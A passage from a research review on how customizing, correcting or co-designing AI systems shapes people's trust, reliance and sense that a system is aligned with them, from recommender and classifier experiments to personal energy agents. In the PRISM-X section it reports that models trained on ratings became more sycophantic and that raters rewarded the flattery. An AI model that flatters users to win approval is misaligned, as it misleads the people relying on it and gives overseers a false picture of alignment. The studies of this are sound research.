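Solomon did not find out what caused the extra reliance, but considered several possibilities. The effort of choosing settings might leave people too tired to examine a recommendation closely. Something like the IKEA effect might make them attached to advice they had helped to produce. Or customizers might form a hunch about the winner, choose statistics that favour that team, then treat the algorithm's agreement as confirmation.

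The data count against the last of these. Participants followed a recommendation more readily when the recommended team was stronger on the emphasized statistics. If customizers had been confirming their own hunches, this tendency should have been stronger in them than in people who could not choose the statistics, but it was not. Solomon suggests that when a recommendation fitted the settings, people in both groups inferred that the algorithm was working and that the recommendation was therefore good.

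People could easily make the same inference about a language model. Suppose someone tells an assistant to be rigorous, and its next answer is full of figures and careful definitions. The answer fits the instruction, so the instruction had some effect, but the figures may still be wrong. In the baseball game, knowing the settings was enough to produce this error, so an outsider who had read the instruction might trust the answer as much as the person who gave the instruction.

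If the baseball result holds for personal agents, the woman in the earlier example might predict no more matches than an equally informed outsider but still check fewer of her agent's answers before they went out. Researchers could detect this problem by counting the errors she let through, but not by surveying her beliefs.

The evidence for customization bias is modest. Solomon ran the customizers first because the non-customizers needed settings to inherit. Assignment was therefore not strictly random, and people who signed up early might differ from those who signed up later, although Solomon found no meaningful differences in the characteristics measured beforehand. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the increase in agreement about the winner could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13 percentage points. Participants didn't learn their scores until the end, so the experiment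 provides little evidence about people who see an assistant's mistakes as they go along.

### When the settings really work

Unlike the baseball settings, a system prompt does have effects. In another experiment, Solomon used a program that did respond to its users. About 150 people chose exercise activities in ten rounds. Each round had assigned preferences, such as fun but not strenuous, and participants earned up to 80 points for choosing an activity that matched those preferences. Assigning the preferences gave every round a best answer, which would have been hard to establish if people had followed their own tastes.

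Customizers told the program how intense and how sociable the activity should be and which muscles it should work, and ranked these by importance. The program then recommended five activities. A separate group got lists that pilot participants had produced for the same preferences. The recommendations were nearly equal in quality, averaging about 46 points for customizers and 45 for the others.

Customizers were again more likely to choose one of the program's recommendations and again scored no better. People who used the program in any form did no better than people who chose without it. Some participants saw a customized and a non-customized list together. When they picked an activity that appeared on only one list, it came from their customized list 79 per cent of the time.

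Solomon concludes that customization bias extends to systems that people can really control, but there is a less worrying explanation. Suppose the assigned preferences make someone think of bowling. That person will probably choose settings that suit bowling, so the program will recommend it, and they will pick what they would have picked anyway. A list based on a stranger's settings could be worth as many points but be less likely to include bowling, so controlling for the quality of the recommendations does not rule out this explanation. The baseball game does rule it out, because its recommendations never changed, so it is better evidence even though its settings were fake.

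Customizers in the exercise study also felt they understood the program better, rating the clarity of its logic at 3.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.2 for people who received a list without any explanation. Some of this may have been real understanding, since the settings showed them what the program took into account. People who felt they understood the program followed its recommendations more, regardless of which version they used or how good the recommendations were.

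Older experiments that Solomon describes did find an increase in confidence. Kotteman and Davis gave people a spreadsheet for financial forecasting. Those who could adjust its inputs were more confident in their decisions than those with a locked version, but performed no better. Kahai and colleagues found the same among people who had helped to build a forecasting model. Both results concern people's confidence in their own decisions. Using a tool can make someone surer of a decision without improving their opinion of the tool, so a questionnaire about an AI assistant would need separate questions about each.

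### A slider that shuffled a Twitter feed

Much of what people want from an assistant is hard to measure. *The illusion of control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) studied social media feeds, where the effect of a setting is also hard to verify. Participants viewed a Twitter feed with a slider meant to adjust how popular the posts were. In the placebo version, moving the slider shuffled the feed at random. People were more satisfied with a feed when it had a control, whether or not the control worked. The placebo raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, according to *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy et al., 2025).

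Vaccaro and colleagues also studied how people interpreted a feed that did not match their setting. Participants often took responsibility for the mismatch, whether the controls were random or real. They also easily explained how unexpected posts fitted the setting. Similar habits could lead people to keep believing that a prompt works despite evidence against it. They may blame their own wording when an assistant ignores an instruction, or decide that an odd reply was what they meant.

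Outside the experiment, the controls on people's own social media had little effect on their satisfaction. Many people improvised instead, for example by scrolling quickly past what they didn't want. This should have raised doubts about whether the one-point effect was general.

Hsu and colleagues, including Vaccaro, tried to find out what had caused it. Their main experiment had 762 participants from a panel drawn at random from US households. Each person browsed a feed for 60 seconds, then rated their satisfaction and how much control they had felt. Nearly all the feeds consisted of tweets on topics participants had picked, such as sports or news, because few people were willing and able to use their own Twitter accounts.

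This time the settings made very little difference. The largest gap in average satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, and the researchers estimated a 96 per cent chance that it was below 0.45 points. That gap was between people with a working slider and people with a shuffled feed and no slider, so it is not a pure placebo effect. One reason the differences were small is that most people ignored the settings. Only 28 per cent of those with the placebo slider used it.

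### Four explanations for the placebo effect

A slider can please people for reasons other than the belief that they have shaped the feed. Hsu and colleagues listed four possible explanations and designed the experiment so that each implied a different result. They gave some participants a button that only swapped the first two threads, to test the effect of clicking alone, and gave others a shuffled feed with no setting, to test the effect of shuffling alone.

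| Explanation | Prediction | Result in the main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations: people judge the feed more kindly because they expect the slider to improve it | People who use either slider feel more in control and are therefore more satisfied | Supported, but the effect was small |
| Clicking: people have learned to associate clicking with satisfaction | Clicking raises satisfaction without a feeling of control, even with the swap button | Little support |
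| Sovereignty: people like having a control available | People with a setting are more satisfied even if they never use it | Little support |
| Randomness: shuffling brings up more varied posts | A shuffled feed is more satisfying even without a setting | Little support |

Among people who used the placebo slider, the estimated probability of feeling in control rose from 8 to 12 per cent. People who felt more in control were also more satisfied. Only the expectations account predicts this pattern.

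The support is indirect, because Hsu and colleagues did not ask participants what they expected. They had a good reason, since asking can strengthen people's expectations. But participants also chose whether to use the slider, and the expectations account implies that hopeful people are more likely to use it. Those people might have felt more in control and enjoyed the feed more even without using it. The researchers adjusted for several differences between participants, including how much control they think they have over their own lives, but could not randomly assign who would be curious enough to try the slider. Klusowski and colleagues showed, using boxes and prizes, how this kind of self-selection can look like an effect of choosing.

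The small effect might have come from testing people who cared little about Twitter, so Hsu and colleagues ran follow-up experiments closer to the original. They added the few people from the main experiment who had used their own feeds, for a total of 123 Twitter users. Some tried a feed with no setting, one with a working slider and one with a placebo slider in turn, as in the earlier study. About 60 per cent of people with sliders now used them. Average satisfaction was still about the same with the working slider as with no setting, and any gain was probably below 0.43 points. The order in which people tried the versions did not explain the difference from the earlier study either.

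The Twitter users who had a slider and left it alone felt more in control than those without one, as the sovereignty account predicts, but they were no more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suspect that "I felt in control" meant different things to different people. Those who left the slider alone may have meant that they could change the feed, while those who used it may have meant that they had changed it. Questionnaires about AI assistants can have the same ambiguity, because the option of writing custom instructions may make people feel in control before they have written any.

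Hsu and colleagues think that the slider in the original experiment may have had a real benefit. Users saw only ten posts unless they moved the slider, which brought up new posts even when the chosen setting had no effect on which ones appeared. The new feed scrolled endlessly, so everyone could find more posts without a slider.

A test of a sham AI setting could easily go wrong in the same way. If changing the setting makes the model write a new reply, people who use the setting can choose between two replies. They would have good reason to be more satisfied than people who saw only one, even though the setting itself did nothing.

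### Algorithms that people can slightly modify

The placebo studies found small effects on people who were already using a system. Having some control can matter much more when people are deciding whether to use a system at all. Many people refuse to rely on an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether they would rely on it if they could modify its output.

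In their first experiment, 288 people estimated how 20 real high school students had ranked on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. The researchers offered most of them a choice between their own estimates and a statistical model's, and told them the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32 per cent chose the model when they could not change its estimates, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each estimate by up to ten percentiles.

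The second experiment, with 816 people, examined how much control was necessary.

| Permitted change to each estimate | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |

Permission to make changes of up to two percentiles worked almost as well as permission to make changes of up to ten, even though two percentiles is trivial for a model that misses by 17.5. People didn't use their whole allowance. In practice, this was close to a placebo control, but not a true one, because the changes did count.

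In these two experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues report no notable differences between the groups in how accurate people thought the model was or how confident they were in it. As in the baseball game, people with some control relied on the system more without rating it more highly. Here the extra reliance helped, because the model was better than most participants and those who could modify it made smaller errors. Relying more on an assistant is harmful only if the person would do better by checking or ignoring it.

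A third experiment did find a difference in belief. Dietvorst and colleagues assigned 818 people to use the model for ten estimates, either with or without the ability to change its output. Afterwards, those who could change it were more satisfied with the process, more likely to think the model was better than they were, and more willing to use an algorithm again. The researchers had suggested beforehand that this satisfaction might affect people's opinion of the model. If so, control may affect belief only after people have worked with a system for a while, and forecasts made before each recommendation, as in the baseball game, might not show the effect.

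It is unclear how far this applies to prompts. Participants compared the model with themselves, so their answers could have differed because they thought less of their own estimates. Adjusting a finished estimate is also closer to correcting a system than to specifying one, since the adjustment doesn't affect what the model does next.

### Telling people that an AI has been adapted to them

A company can claim that an assistant is personalized without giving the user anything to do. Several experiments reviewed by Hsu and colleagues show that a claim alone can affect people's experience and judgment. Denisova and Cairns told players that an AI was adapting a game to them, and the players felt more immersed although there was no such AI. In other studies, a fictitious AI made people think they had performed better, even when the researchers described the AI as unreliable. People also judged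 an "emotion meter" for writing to be accurate when its readings were random.

The dating site OkCupid did something similar to its users in about 2014, without their informed consent. It showed some pairs a high compatibility score regardless of their real one. These users were almost twice as likely to start and keep up a conversation as people who saw a low score. Like alignment, compatibility concerns how well something suits a particular person, so it is a closer comparison than accuracy at baseball. But sending messages is a form of reliance, and the users may have been curious about the match without believing in it.

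None of these people had specified anything, so the results cannot be participation effects. In the worked example, a false claim about personalization would raise the outsider's forecast as well as the woman's, adding to the error they share and leaving the difference between them unchanged. In the baseball experiments, too, what Solomon told people about the algorithm influenced their expectations far more than the chance to configure it did.

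People can also fail to notice real personalization. *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026) describes a randomized study of GUIDE, a tool that adapts its activities to what the user has written. Users rated how personalized it felt at 3.39 on average, and the control group rated their version at 3.40. Comments from GUIDE's users suggest that the feeling varied within a single activity. One person found the reflection steps relevant but thought that a timer in the same activity had nothing to do with them. Something else may have made the control version feel personal, but the result is still a reason not to use a sense of personalization as a measure of how much a system has adapted.

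Other research on language models examines the relationship between user and system. *Tailored to you* (2026), for example, examines whether personalization makes people feel closer to an AI and more willing to confide in it. Only a sham version, in which users are told that replies are personalized when they aren't, could separate the effect of that belief from the effect of different replies.

In such an experiment, every participant could receive the same prepared replies. The researchers would tell one group that they were using a standard assistant and a second group that the developer had tailored it to their answers on a questionnaire. A third group would write their own instructions, which the researchers would discard. All participants would then predict how often the assistant's answers to new questions would match their own. If the second group gave higher forecasts than the first,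 the claim of personalization would be responsible. If the third group's forecasts were higher still, that would be evidence of a participation effect.

The deception would limit which instructions researchers could study. Someone who asked for replies in French would immediately notice that the assistant was ignoring the request, but someone who asked it to respect their values might never notice. In a less drastic version, the assistant would follow each person's first set of instructions and ignore only the later revisions. If people's forecasts still rose with every revision, better replies couldn't be the reason.

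## Experiments on giving feedback to a system

People can also shape a system by marking its outputs right or wrong. This requires them to look for the system's mistakes, which someone who chooses settings in advance may never do. In several experiments, giving feedback lowered people's opinion of a system or left it unchanged, which is the best evidence that involvement does not automatically inflate it. Most of these experiments used simple classifiers, programs that sort images or texts into categories, and measured trust or perceived accuracy. None of the classifier experiments measured how well participants thought the system reflected what they wanted.

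### Correcting a face detector

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), 153 online workers reviewed 90 images in three rounds of 30. An AI had supposedly drawn a box around every human face it found, but the researchers had placed the boxes by hand. They included errors in 18 images, either leaving a face without a box or putting a box around something that was not a face.

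All participants said whether the system had got each image right. About half also had to fix its errors by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds each time while it supposedly did so. They told the others only that their answers would go to the research team at the end.

Participants' corrections had no effect on the system. In each group, its accuracy rose from 70 to 80 to 90 per cent over the three rounds for some participants, fell by the same steps for others, and stayed at 80 for the rest. Honeycutt and colleagues expected participants who gave corrections to trust the system more if it improved and less if it didn't, partly because people in groups lose trust when their input is ignored.

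Participants who corrected the system thought it was less accurate than the other participants did, and trusted it less. There was no sign that either difference depended on whether the system had improved. The trust score combined three statements: that the system was reliable, that its outputs were as good as a highly competent person's, and that it was easy to follow. Giving corrections accounted for 3.5 per cent of the variation in accuracy estimates and 4.9 per cent of the variation in trust. The trust figure corresponds to a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. If trust scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the people who made no corrections trusted the system more than the average corrector did.

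The correctors could tell when the system improved. Those who saw its accuracy rise were more likely to agree that it used their information correctly than those who saw it stay the same. But the researchers found no evidence that improvement protected the system's reputation. With only about 25 people in each combination of conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a protective effect.

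Honeycutt and colleagues think that people remember errors better after correcting them. Participants who made corrections could approve a good image quickly but had to work on a bad one. They therefore spent more of their time on the system's failures, and may have overestimated how common those failures were. The other group noticed the same errors, since everyone had to judge every image, but did not spend time correcting them.

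The researchers also suggest that correctors may have resented the extra work. They didn't test how well people remembered the errors, so the experiment can't separate memory from annoyance. A further experiment could do so by making some participants redraw the correct boxes as well. They would have even more work, but the errors would no longer get special attention.

### Corrections and the belief that they matter

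The 2020 experiment is also ambiguous because the participants who fixed the boxes believed that the system was learning from them, so either the fixing or the belief could have lowered their trust. The same three researchers separated the two in the first of three experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. Some participants fixed boxes but thought their corrections would go only to the researchers, while others marked images right or wrong and thought the system was learning from their answers. The system's accuracy stayed at 80 per cent for everyone.

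Believing that the system was learning did not significantly affect people's estimates of its accuracy, their trust in it, or how much they thought it had changed. This is the experiment's most relevant result, because people who help specify an AI system also believe that their input has shaped it. If that belief were enough to inflate people's opinions of a system, those who held it should have given higher ratings.

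The test was not strong, though. When people told that the system was learning were asked whether it used their feedback correctly, their average answer was only 4.7 out of 7, so many of them were unsure. They also saw no real improvement in the system, which might have cancelled any pride they took in teaching it.

Correcting the boxes had less effect than in 2020. Correctors perceived a larger decline in the system than the other participants did, but the difference in estimated accuracy narrowly missed statistical significance, and trust did not differ significantly. The researchers nevertheless write in the paper's abstract that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy when answers were objective. Their 2020 experiment supports that statement much better than this one does.

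The new experiment was also only partly independent, because the researchers reused data from 2020 for two of its four groups. With 107 participants, it had roughly a one-in-three chance of missing a difference in trust as large as the original one. Together, the two experiments make a modest loss of trust plausible, but the second adds little evidence for it.

### When feedback is a matter of opinion

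Whether a box contains a face is a matter of fact. The researchers suspected that people would react differently if their feedback expressed their own judgment, because they might feel they were making the system think more like them. In the other two experiments, participants therefore reviewed textbook passages that a real but deliberately flawed classifier had labelled as history or computer science. The classifier labelled 80 per cent of the passages correctly in each of three rounds of 15.

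The classifier also showed the five words that had most influenced each label. One group gave the system no feedback. A second group corrected the system's labels and rated how relevant the words were. A third group did the same and also replaced the words with their own list. There is no single correct list of the five most relevant words, though some choices are clearly bad. Both feedback groups believed that the system was updating between rounds, but it never changed.

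The main differences between the two text experiments were that one used online workers, who all saw the passages in the same order, and the other used university students, who saw the three sets of passages in varying orders. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if feedback had no effect.

| | Faces | Text, fixed order | Text, varied order |
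|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 | 144 | 94 |
| Effect of feedback type on estimated accuracy | Lower with corrections, but not significantly (p = 0.050) | Not significant (p = 0.389) | Not significant (p = 0.422) |
| Effect of feedback type on trust | Not significant | Not significant (p = 0.431) | Not significant (p = 0.226) |
| Change in estimated accuracy over the rounds | Fell | Rose | Rose |
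| Change in true accuracy | None | None | None |

Giving feedback on the text classifier neither lowered nor raised trust. More surprisingly, people in every group thought the classifier was improving, including the group that gave no feedback and had no reason to think the system would change. Participation therefore can't explain this mistaken belief.

Part of the apparent improvement may have come from the order of the passages. The round accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in accuracy estimates when the order was fixed, but only 4.5 per cent when it varied, although the change of participants may also have contributed to this difference. The researchers suggest that people gradually adapted their reasoning to the system's. Someone who repeatedly sees "empire" highlighted may come to find it a sensible clue, and then judge the classifier more favourably. If this explanation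 is right, a specifier who reads an assistant's reasons every day could come to agree with it more even if the assistant has moved no closer to the specifier's views.

The researchers attribute the contrast between faces and text to the subjectivity of the feedback, but they acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity within an experiment. The text classifier also gave explanations, while the face detector did not, and participants in the text experiment judged half as many items. Only the choice of words was a matter of opinion. Participants still estimated accuracy on a question with a right answer, namely whether a passage came from a history book or a computer science book. When someone asks whether an assistant shares their values, both their feedback and what they are estimating depend on their own judgment.

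Some research the team reviews does suggest that expressing preferences can raise people's opinion of a system. Users of a tool that recommended academic papers rated the same recommendations as more relevant when they could adjust how the tool weighted its sources of information. Perceived relevance to one's own interests is closer to perceived alignment than perceived accuracy at finding faces is. But adjusting weights is more like choosing settings than correcting mistakes, and the users did not have to focus on what the tool had got wrong.

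### Lower perceived accuracy with higher trust

In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues found that giving a system feedback sometimes raised people's trust in it, even though the feedback concerned facts. They asked 180 people to imagine sorting their boss's emails with a classifier that labelled each one as hockey or baseball and was right about three-quarters of the time. Another 180 people used a version that was right about 95 per cent of the time.

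Each participant reviewed 20 emails. Some gave no feedback to the classifier, some confirmed or corrected its labels, and some gave it three words that they thought would help it classify the email. Half of each group also saw the three words that had most influenced the classifier's answer. The researchers told participants that any feedback would take effect only after the review, so nobody's ratings could reflect an improvement they had seen.

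With the weaker classifier, both kinds of feedback increased trust and reduced frustration, but supplying words lowered perceived accuracy compared with giving no feedback. The wording of the questions may explain this difference. For accuracy, people were asked whether the classifier "is able to distinguish" the two sports. For trust, they were asked whether they "would trust" it with their boss's emails, which they could have taken to mean the version updated with their feedback. The drop in perceived accuracy fits the idea that working on errors makes them memorable, while the rise in trust suggests that people also expected their feedback to fix those errors.

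They had some reason to expect this, so the extra trust was not necessarily a mistake. When Smith-Renner and colleagues later applied each person's feedback, the weaker classifier's average accuracy rose from 76.5 to 83.6 per cent with corrected labels, and to 86.2 per cent with suggested words.

The participants' expectations look too high. The researchers showed people an email that the weaker classifier had got wrong and asked how it would now classify it. Among those who had given feedback, 82 per cent thought it would get the email right, and the answers for a similar but new email followed much the same pattern. The actual updates removed only about 30 to 40 per cent of the classifier's errors overall. This comparison is rough, because a classifier should do better on emails close to those it has just learned from.

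People who had given no feedback were overoptimistic too. Of them, 53 per cent expected the weaker classifier to correct its mistake, even though the classifier was not going to change. Only 13 per cent explained that it had nothing to learn from. One participant wrote that such programs "get better as they function". Much of the optimism therefore did not come from giving feedback.

With the stronger classifier, by contrast, people who had to suggest words without seeing the classifier's own words trusted it less than people who neither gave feedback nor saw an explanation. Only two of the 20 emails contained errors, so the memory of many mistakes probably doesn't explain the lower trust. Smith-Renner and colleagues think people may not want to give detailed feedback unless they understand why a system needs it.

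Suggesting words still made people expect more improvement from the stronger classifier, although this feedback raised its accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. Marking labels right or wrong did not significantly raise expectations for either classifier, and some people complained that they wanted to tell the classifier why it was wrong. A user who clicks thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer may likewise expect less improvement than one who writes an explanation.

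Research on robots also provides evidence that teaching can raise trust. In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, Chi and Malle (2024) tested the effect of interactive teaching after two earlier investigations had disagreed. They conclude that it can restore and increase people's trust in a robot that learns imperfectly. This trust may partly be confidence that the robot can learn, which is compatible with an accurate view of its current mistakes.

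None of these classifier experiments measured reliance. A person could have a low opinion of a system they had corrected and still follow its advice too readily, as customization bias would predict.

### Raters of a language model's answers

Rating a chatbot's answers combines both kinds of feedback. Whether a sum is correct is an objective matter, like whether a box contains a face, but whether an answer about euthanasia is respectful enough depends on the rater. The loss of trust in the face experiment should therefore carry over best to factual mistakes. Ratings that express values are more like the feedback in the text experiments, which found no loss of trust. Those experiments didn't find a rise in trust either, so they give no reason to expect inflation among people who rate a model according to their values.

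Even factual errors can reduce a rater's trust in a model only if the rater notices them. Anyone can see whether a box surrounds a dog, but a false statement about tax law may look just like a true one. Jones and colleagues found that when people didn't learn the right answers, their reliance on an AI advisor didn't change systematically over successive conversations, whether the advisor was consistently right, consistently wrong or mixed. A rater who can't recognize errors may therefore review hundreds of answers without becoming more sceptical.

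People sometimes discover a system's errors only after rating it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated chatbot conversations when they happened and again afterwards. Trust ratings changed in 40 of the 71 conversations rated both times, and 32 of those changes were downward. Some participants had tried the chatbot's recommendation in the meantime, and others had checked what it told them. Eight people are too few to establish how common this is, but the study suggests that people often give immediate ratings before they have the evidence that would lower them.

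Some professional raters, who see errors all day, have become very distrustful of chatbots. BGR's *Many AI Experts Don't Trust AI Chatbots* describes a Google rater who advises friends and family to avoid them after seeing how bad the training data was. This fits the idea that working on errors makes them memorable. But journalists don't interview a random sample of raters, and the raters they interviewed also complained of vague instructions and unrealistic time limits, which would give them other reasons to doubt the product.

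Raters can also be wrong about what a system learns from their ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,396 people's ratings of 29,347 answers in PRISM, a public dataset from 2023. People around the world had stated in a survey what they wanted from AI and then rated answers from 21 language models. Features that the survey never mentioned, such as length and formatting, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as textual measures of the qualities it asked about.

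People did have some idea of what they wanted. Those who said they valued a quality tended to prefer models that other participants saw as strong in it, and those who asked in writing for shorter answers also gave less weight to length in their ratings. But someone who says they want factual answers and then rewards long ones could train a model to be long-winded while believing they had taught it to be accurate.

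People may not remember which answers they preferred. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the page asking for an explanation showed the rejected answer as if they had chosen it. Participants missed 91 per cent of these swaps. One participant chose an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate" although it called Lucifer a planet.

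If people can defend an answer they rejected, they might also defend a model's answers after hearing that it had learned from their choices. Wu did not test this. The participants also had little reason to care about answers to other people's questions, so they might be harder to fool about an assistant that spoke on their behalf.

### Models trained on people's own ratings

Researchers need to know how much raters' feedback improved a model before they can tell whether those raters overrate it. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring this improvement in *PRISM-X*. They invited 530 of the PRISM participants back two years later to talk with four models, without saying which was which. The first was a small, publicly available Llama model. The second was the same model after further training on everyone's ratings, and the third had also learned a separate adjustment for each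 person from that person's own ratings. The fourth received a description of the user in its prompt.

People preferred the models trained on ratings to the original model. On a 100-point scale, they rated the one adjusted to them 5.8 points higher than the original and the one trained on pooled ratings 4.3 points higher, so individual adjustment added only about 1.5 points. The adjusted model also scored about 1.5 points higher than the pooled one when people rated how likely each model was to know their preferences and be personalized to them.

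The small difference agrees with the analysis by Chen and colleagues, who tried to predict which answers PRISM participants would choose. Adding information about the individual improved the predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, while using a better model of everyone's preferences improved them by 1.11 points. PRISM contains only about six conversations per person, so someone who had given thousands of ratings might get more from an individual adjustment.

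People's sense of personalization may also have reflected how much they liked a reply. They saw one reply from each of the four models, and in 79 per cent of trials they preferred the one that felt most personalized. They may have liked replies that suited them, or they may have assumed that a reply they liked came from a model that knew them. If they made that assumption, their sense of personalization would be poor evidence that a model was aligned.

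Training on ratings had a side effect that could make this worse. According to another AI model that graded the conversations, the trained models were more sycophantic, meaning they agreed too readily and flattered people. Participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations, even after Kirk and colleagues accounted for length and other traits. Raters could therefore help produce a model that seems to share their views because it rarely contradicts them. An outsider would probably enjoy the flattery too, so sycophancy could widen the calibration gap without creating a participation effect.

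*PRISM-X* does not measure trust, nor does it measure a participation effect, because participants never learned which model had been trained on their ratings. *Tailored to you*, a five-day experiment with 992 people, compares an ordinary model with models that used either past conversations or survey answers, so it doesn't involve ratings. No published study appears to have measured whether people trust a language model more, or think it is better aligned with them, because they know it learned from their ratings.

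There is some reason to think knowing this might matter. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated the acceptability of personalization methods that use people's explicit preferences or judgments at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer what people want from things like their demographics or chat history. The score combined usefulness, comfort and a sense of autonomy, so it mostly shows that people like being asked, though they might also expect more of the result.

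Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment and telling each person that one randomly chosen model had learned from their ratings. They could then compare any rise in that model's scores with the 1.5 points that individual training added in the blind test. This would give a first indication of whether believing they influenced a model raises people's scores for it more than actually influencing it does.

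## Personal agents that people helped to design

A personal agent is meant to speak for its owner, who can say whether its answers are right. Nobody in the feedback experiments judged a system of this kind. Fell let 12 people correct and test such an agent, asked how well it represented them, and compared its answers with theirs on questions not used to build it. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether people overrate a system they helped to specify.

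### Describing a person to a model

Fell chose the participants from a UK online panel so that they varied in age, gender, home technology and experience with AI. Five used chatbots daily, and two had tried them only once or twice. Each completed a survey about their values, personality, home and finances. GPT-5, running inside Microsoft's Copilot, turned each person's answers into a few paragraphs describing them.

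In a video interview of about an hour, Fell operated the model while the participant said what to change. Most changes were additions, such as caring duties, health conditions or heating routines. One woman wanted to add that she would "rather be cold and have beautiful windows". Corrections usually toned down praise. One man, responding to a description of him as environmentally responsible, said that "whether I really am is another matter".

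Participants then tested their agents on energy scenarios. In one, a tariff cut the bill by a third but left too little power for cookers and kettles on winter evenings. The participant answered aloud, and the agent's answer appeared on screen. If the two answers differed a lot, the model received both along with the participant's comments and proposed changes to the description. The agent then answered the scenario again.

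When Fell asked at the end how well the agents represented their owners, eight of the 12 responses were broadly positive, two were middling and two were critical. Four people volunteered percentages. One was delighted with her agent and said it was 80 per cent of the way there, while another person's answer of 75 per cent was among the critical responses. These verdicts are therefore only a rough guide to how many matches a person expects.

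In a follow-up survey, ten participants strongly agreed that the final agent did a good job of representing their preferences, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed. The participants had just answered new scenarios but had not seen their agents' answers.

### The agents' answers to new questions

The new scenarios were set in 2035. Participants decided, for example, whether to let a supplier turn down their heating for a £10 bonus, how large a discount to request from a school selling its solar power, and whether households should be able to pay to avoid blackouts. Fell separately asked the agents the same questions.

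Some agents took the same side as their owners on every question, and others on almost none. In only one case was one strongly in favour and the other strongly against. The smaller mismatches followed a pattern. Some people neither supported nor opposed a proposal, but no agent gave that answer. Agents also chose "strongly" more often than people did. The discounts people wanted from the school varied widely, while the agents' figures clustered around the middle of the scale.

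The agents had been just as decisive in the interviews, although they were prompted to include hesitations and contradictions if the person thought that way. Fell suggests two causes. Some ideas go together so consistently in a model's training text that a personal description hardly affects the answer. Later training also rewards answers that sound helpful and reasonable, which discourages indecision.

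Agents matched their owners best on questions where the participants largely agreed with one another, such as whether people should be able to pay to escape restrictions. An agent could match nearly everyone on such a question by ignoring its description and giving the most popular answer, so these matches are poor evidence that an agent has captured anything particular to its owner. Questions that divide people are a better test, and the agents did worse on them.

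### A correction that did not carry over

One interview scenario concerned a social tariff, a discount on energy for households on certain benefits. The agents favoured the idea by default, but two participants did not. Small changes to an agent's description did not reverse its answer. An agent ruled out a social tariff only when its description said specifically that its owner preferred other ways of helping people with their bills.

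A related proposal in the follow-up survey would give households on welfare benefits a price cap 20 per cent lower than everyone else's if they let their supplier control when their heating ran. One agent with the corrected description opposed this, citing its owner's preference for other kinds of support, but its owner chose "neither support nor oppose".

The correction had recorded the participant's conclusion about one proposal, which gave the agent little help in judging how the same person would weigh a different discount with new conditions. This happened even though the prompt for revising descriptions instructed the model to look for habits of thought likely to apply to other questions. The participant's view may also have softened since the interview.

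A proposal about electric cars caused a different problem, because the interviews had not covered cars. It would cut everyone's charging speed by a quarter during long periods of low renewable generation. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides, the agent supported the proposal and the owner opposed it. Owners worried about needing the car urgently, while the agents' explanations focused on the benefits to the electricity grid. Where agents lacked specific information, they tended to appeal to their owner's "core values".

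A person who compared their own answer with their agent's would have found one mistake about cars, but would have needed all 12 pairs of answers to see that the mistakes were in the same direction. Fell considers this the most serious risk, because thousands of agents with the same slight bias could distort a public consultation or a market while each owner remained satisfied.

### The "overtrust engine"

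Fell uses this term for several influences that together may have made participants too confident in their agents. One was limited testing that usually ended well, because a bad answer led to a revision and often a better answer. The session did not show participants which subjects remained untested.

Another is the Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept general statements as personal when told that the statements describe them. The psychologist Bertram Forer published a classroom demonstration of it in 1949. An agent whose answers stress choice, fairness and transparency will sound right to many people. Co-design could strengthen the effect, because participants saw their own details added to the agent's description and had good reason to think its answers were based on those details.

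However, almost all the participants liked the provisional description before they had edited it, though one called it "somewhat generic". By then they had contributed only their survey answers, so at least some of their approval cannot have come from correcting and testing the agent.

Positivity may also have contributed. Participants were excited when an answer matched and disappointed when it did not, and Fell thinks they may have remembered the successes better than the failures, perhaps partly because of the IKEA effect. Honeycutt and colleagues, however, suggested that people who corrected their face detector's errors remembered those errors better. The two suggestions are compatible because the face detector kept making mistakes after each correction, whereas interview participants usually saw the corrected answer straight away.

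The last influence is social desirability, the wish to look good to others or to oneself. One participant favoured electricity prices that varied by time of day for people on a social tariff, partly because this might discourage them from sitting and watching television. The agent's answer contradicted this opinion, stressing how hard it could be for such households to change when they used power. The participant still said that it had cleverly captured "everything that I would want".

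Of these influences, only positivity that comes from ownership clearly requires someone to have helped. Anyone who watched the interview would have seen the same successful tests. The Barnum effect and social desirability depend on being the person described, not on having helped to write the description. With personal agents, the person described has nearly always helped to write the description. To separate the effects of these two roles, researchers would need to study people whose agents someone else had corrected for them.

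### When people move towards their agents

An agent and its owner can come to agree because the agent changes, the owner changes, or both do. Several of Fell's participants thought the agent's answer was better than their own, and some changed their minds after reading it.

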